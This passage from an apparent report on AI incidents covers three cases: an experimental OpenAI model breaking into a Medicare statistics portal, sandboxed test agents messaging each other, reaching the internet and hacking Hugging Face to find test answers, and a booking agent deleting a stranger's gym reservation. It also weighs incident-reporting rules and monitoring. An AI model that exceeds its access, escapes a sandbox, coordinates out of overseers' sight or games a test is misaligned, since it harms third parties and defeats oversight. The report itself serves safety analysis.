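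The limit of four dangerous drafts a month comes from the assurance case, which claims that at most one draft in 10,000 is dangerous. At that rate, the agent's 7,200 drafts a month would contain 0.72 dangerous ones on average. Four or more would occur by chance in about 0.6% of months, so an agent that just meets the claim would reach the limit only about once in 13 years. The count includes only the dangerous drafts that someone notices, so an engineer should also check a random sample of the drafts the planner approved.

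For its own research, OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. At the utility, any planner on shift should be able to stop the agent, but only the engineer responsible for the assurance case should be able to restart it.

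### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures, and while searching it found a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length. In the statement, OpenAI apologises for the incident and for its response. It has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

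The model was for internal use and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It also had live access to the internet, and no monitor alerted anyone. OpenAI has since blocked live access in these research environments and now gives models stored copies of web pages instead. It says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and called in staff. The portal was also at fault, because its public reporting interface would carry out instructions from someone with no account or password.

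OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of earlier training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about a month later, on 10 September. That was 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The notice went to a mailbox for tips from the public, where agency staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard a week after that.

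OpenAI attributed its month of silence to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Yet the notice was inaccurate even after that wait. The notice said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, which the company's later statement contradicts. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

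### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident began in tests of OpenAI models' hacking skills. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The sandboxes could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents found ways to leave each other messages on that server and to make it send requests to the internet for them. They then looked for answers to their test tasks, and from 10 July they used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

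Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Some agents had found the expected answer days earlier but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they found it.

OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a server outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Their engineers removed exposed credentials, closed one known route and rebuilt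 the server, and the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the same day the timeline gives for the rebuilt server.

That restart was a failure of change control. The rebuilt server was a new configuration, and the agents resumed work on it before anyone had verified that it would isolate them.

Disclosure was much faster than in the Medicare case. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) told Hugging Face and the public. The company therefore disclosed its connection to the intrusion two days after its own alert, but about eight weeks after the first signs that its agents had internet access. A technical report followed on 26 August. METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, published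 the results of an independent investigation on the same day.

### The gym waiting list

In the third case, which involved no laboratory, an Australian named Andrew used OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks, to book gym classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third, and then told him it could not put the person back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

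IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that the booking software never checked whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. Nothing on Andrew's side required the agent to get approval before taking an action that affected someone else and that it couldn't undo. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that Australia's cyber security centre responded by repeating its advice that a person should review and approve what agents do, particularly where other people or outside services are involved.

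When Andrew learned that the cancellation was permanent, he had the agent report the flaw to the software supplier. ABC News made it public on 10 August. IBTimes UK found no evidence that anyone told the customer who lost the place. The harm was trivial, but a similar agent with access to a hospital's waiting list could cancel a patient's place.

### Reporting incidents

Aviation has rules for incidents like these, even when nobody is hurt. Under the European Union's Regulation 376/2014, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers must report listed safety occurrences within 72 hours, and their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976. It removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accident investigators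 publish their findings so that other airlines can act on them.

Reporting duties for AI are newer and mostly depend on serious harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which it defines by outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts under that law if it causes death or bodily injury. The Medicare breach caused neither, so this part of the definition wouldn't have covered it. An airline, by comparison, would have to report a dangerous loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

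British plans come closer to the aviation model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The amendments are also meant to ensure that serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed. Many details are still undecided, and Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines an incident.

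Australia is moving the same way. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, much as pilots can, though the deadline is still unclear. But the government released only the recommendations and withheld the findings, which are the part other agencies could learn from.

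A reporting deadline alone would have cut only 26 days from the 84-day delay in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had had to report within 72 hours of recording the breach on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August. The other 58 days would have remained, because for almost all of that time OpenAI didn't know what its model had done. The dates support Baker's argument that mandatory reporting has to come with oversight of agents as they run, though her company sells security products and would gain from such a requirement.

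The utility probably has no legal duty to report a dangerous draft that its planner catches. It should still record the alarm, the draft and the model version, and send the record to the supplier and to other water companies that use the same model, because a planner at one of them might approve a similar draft.
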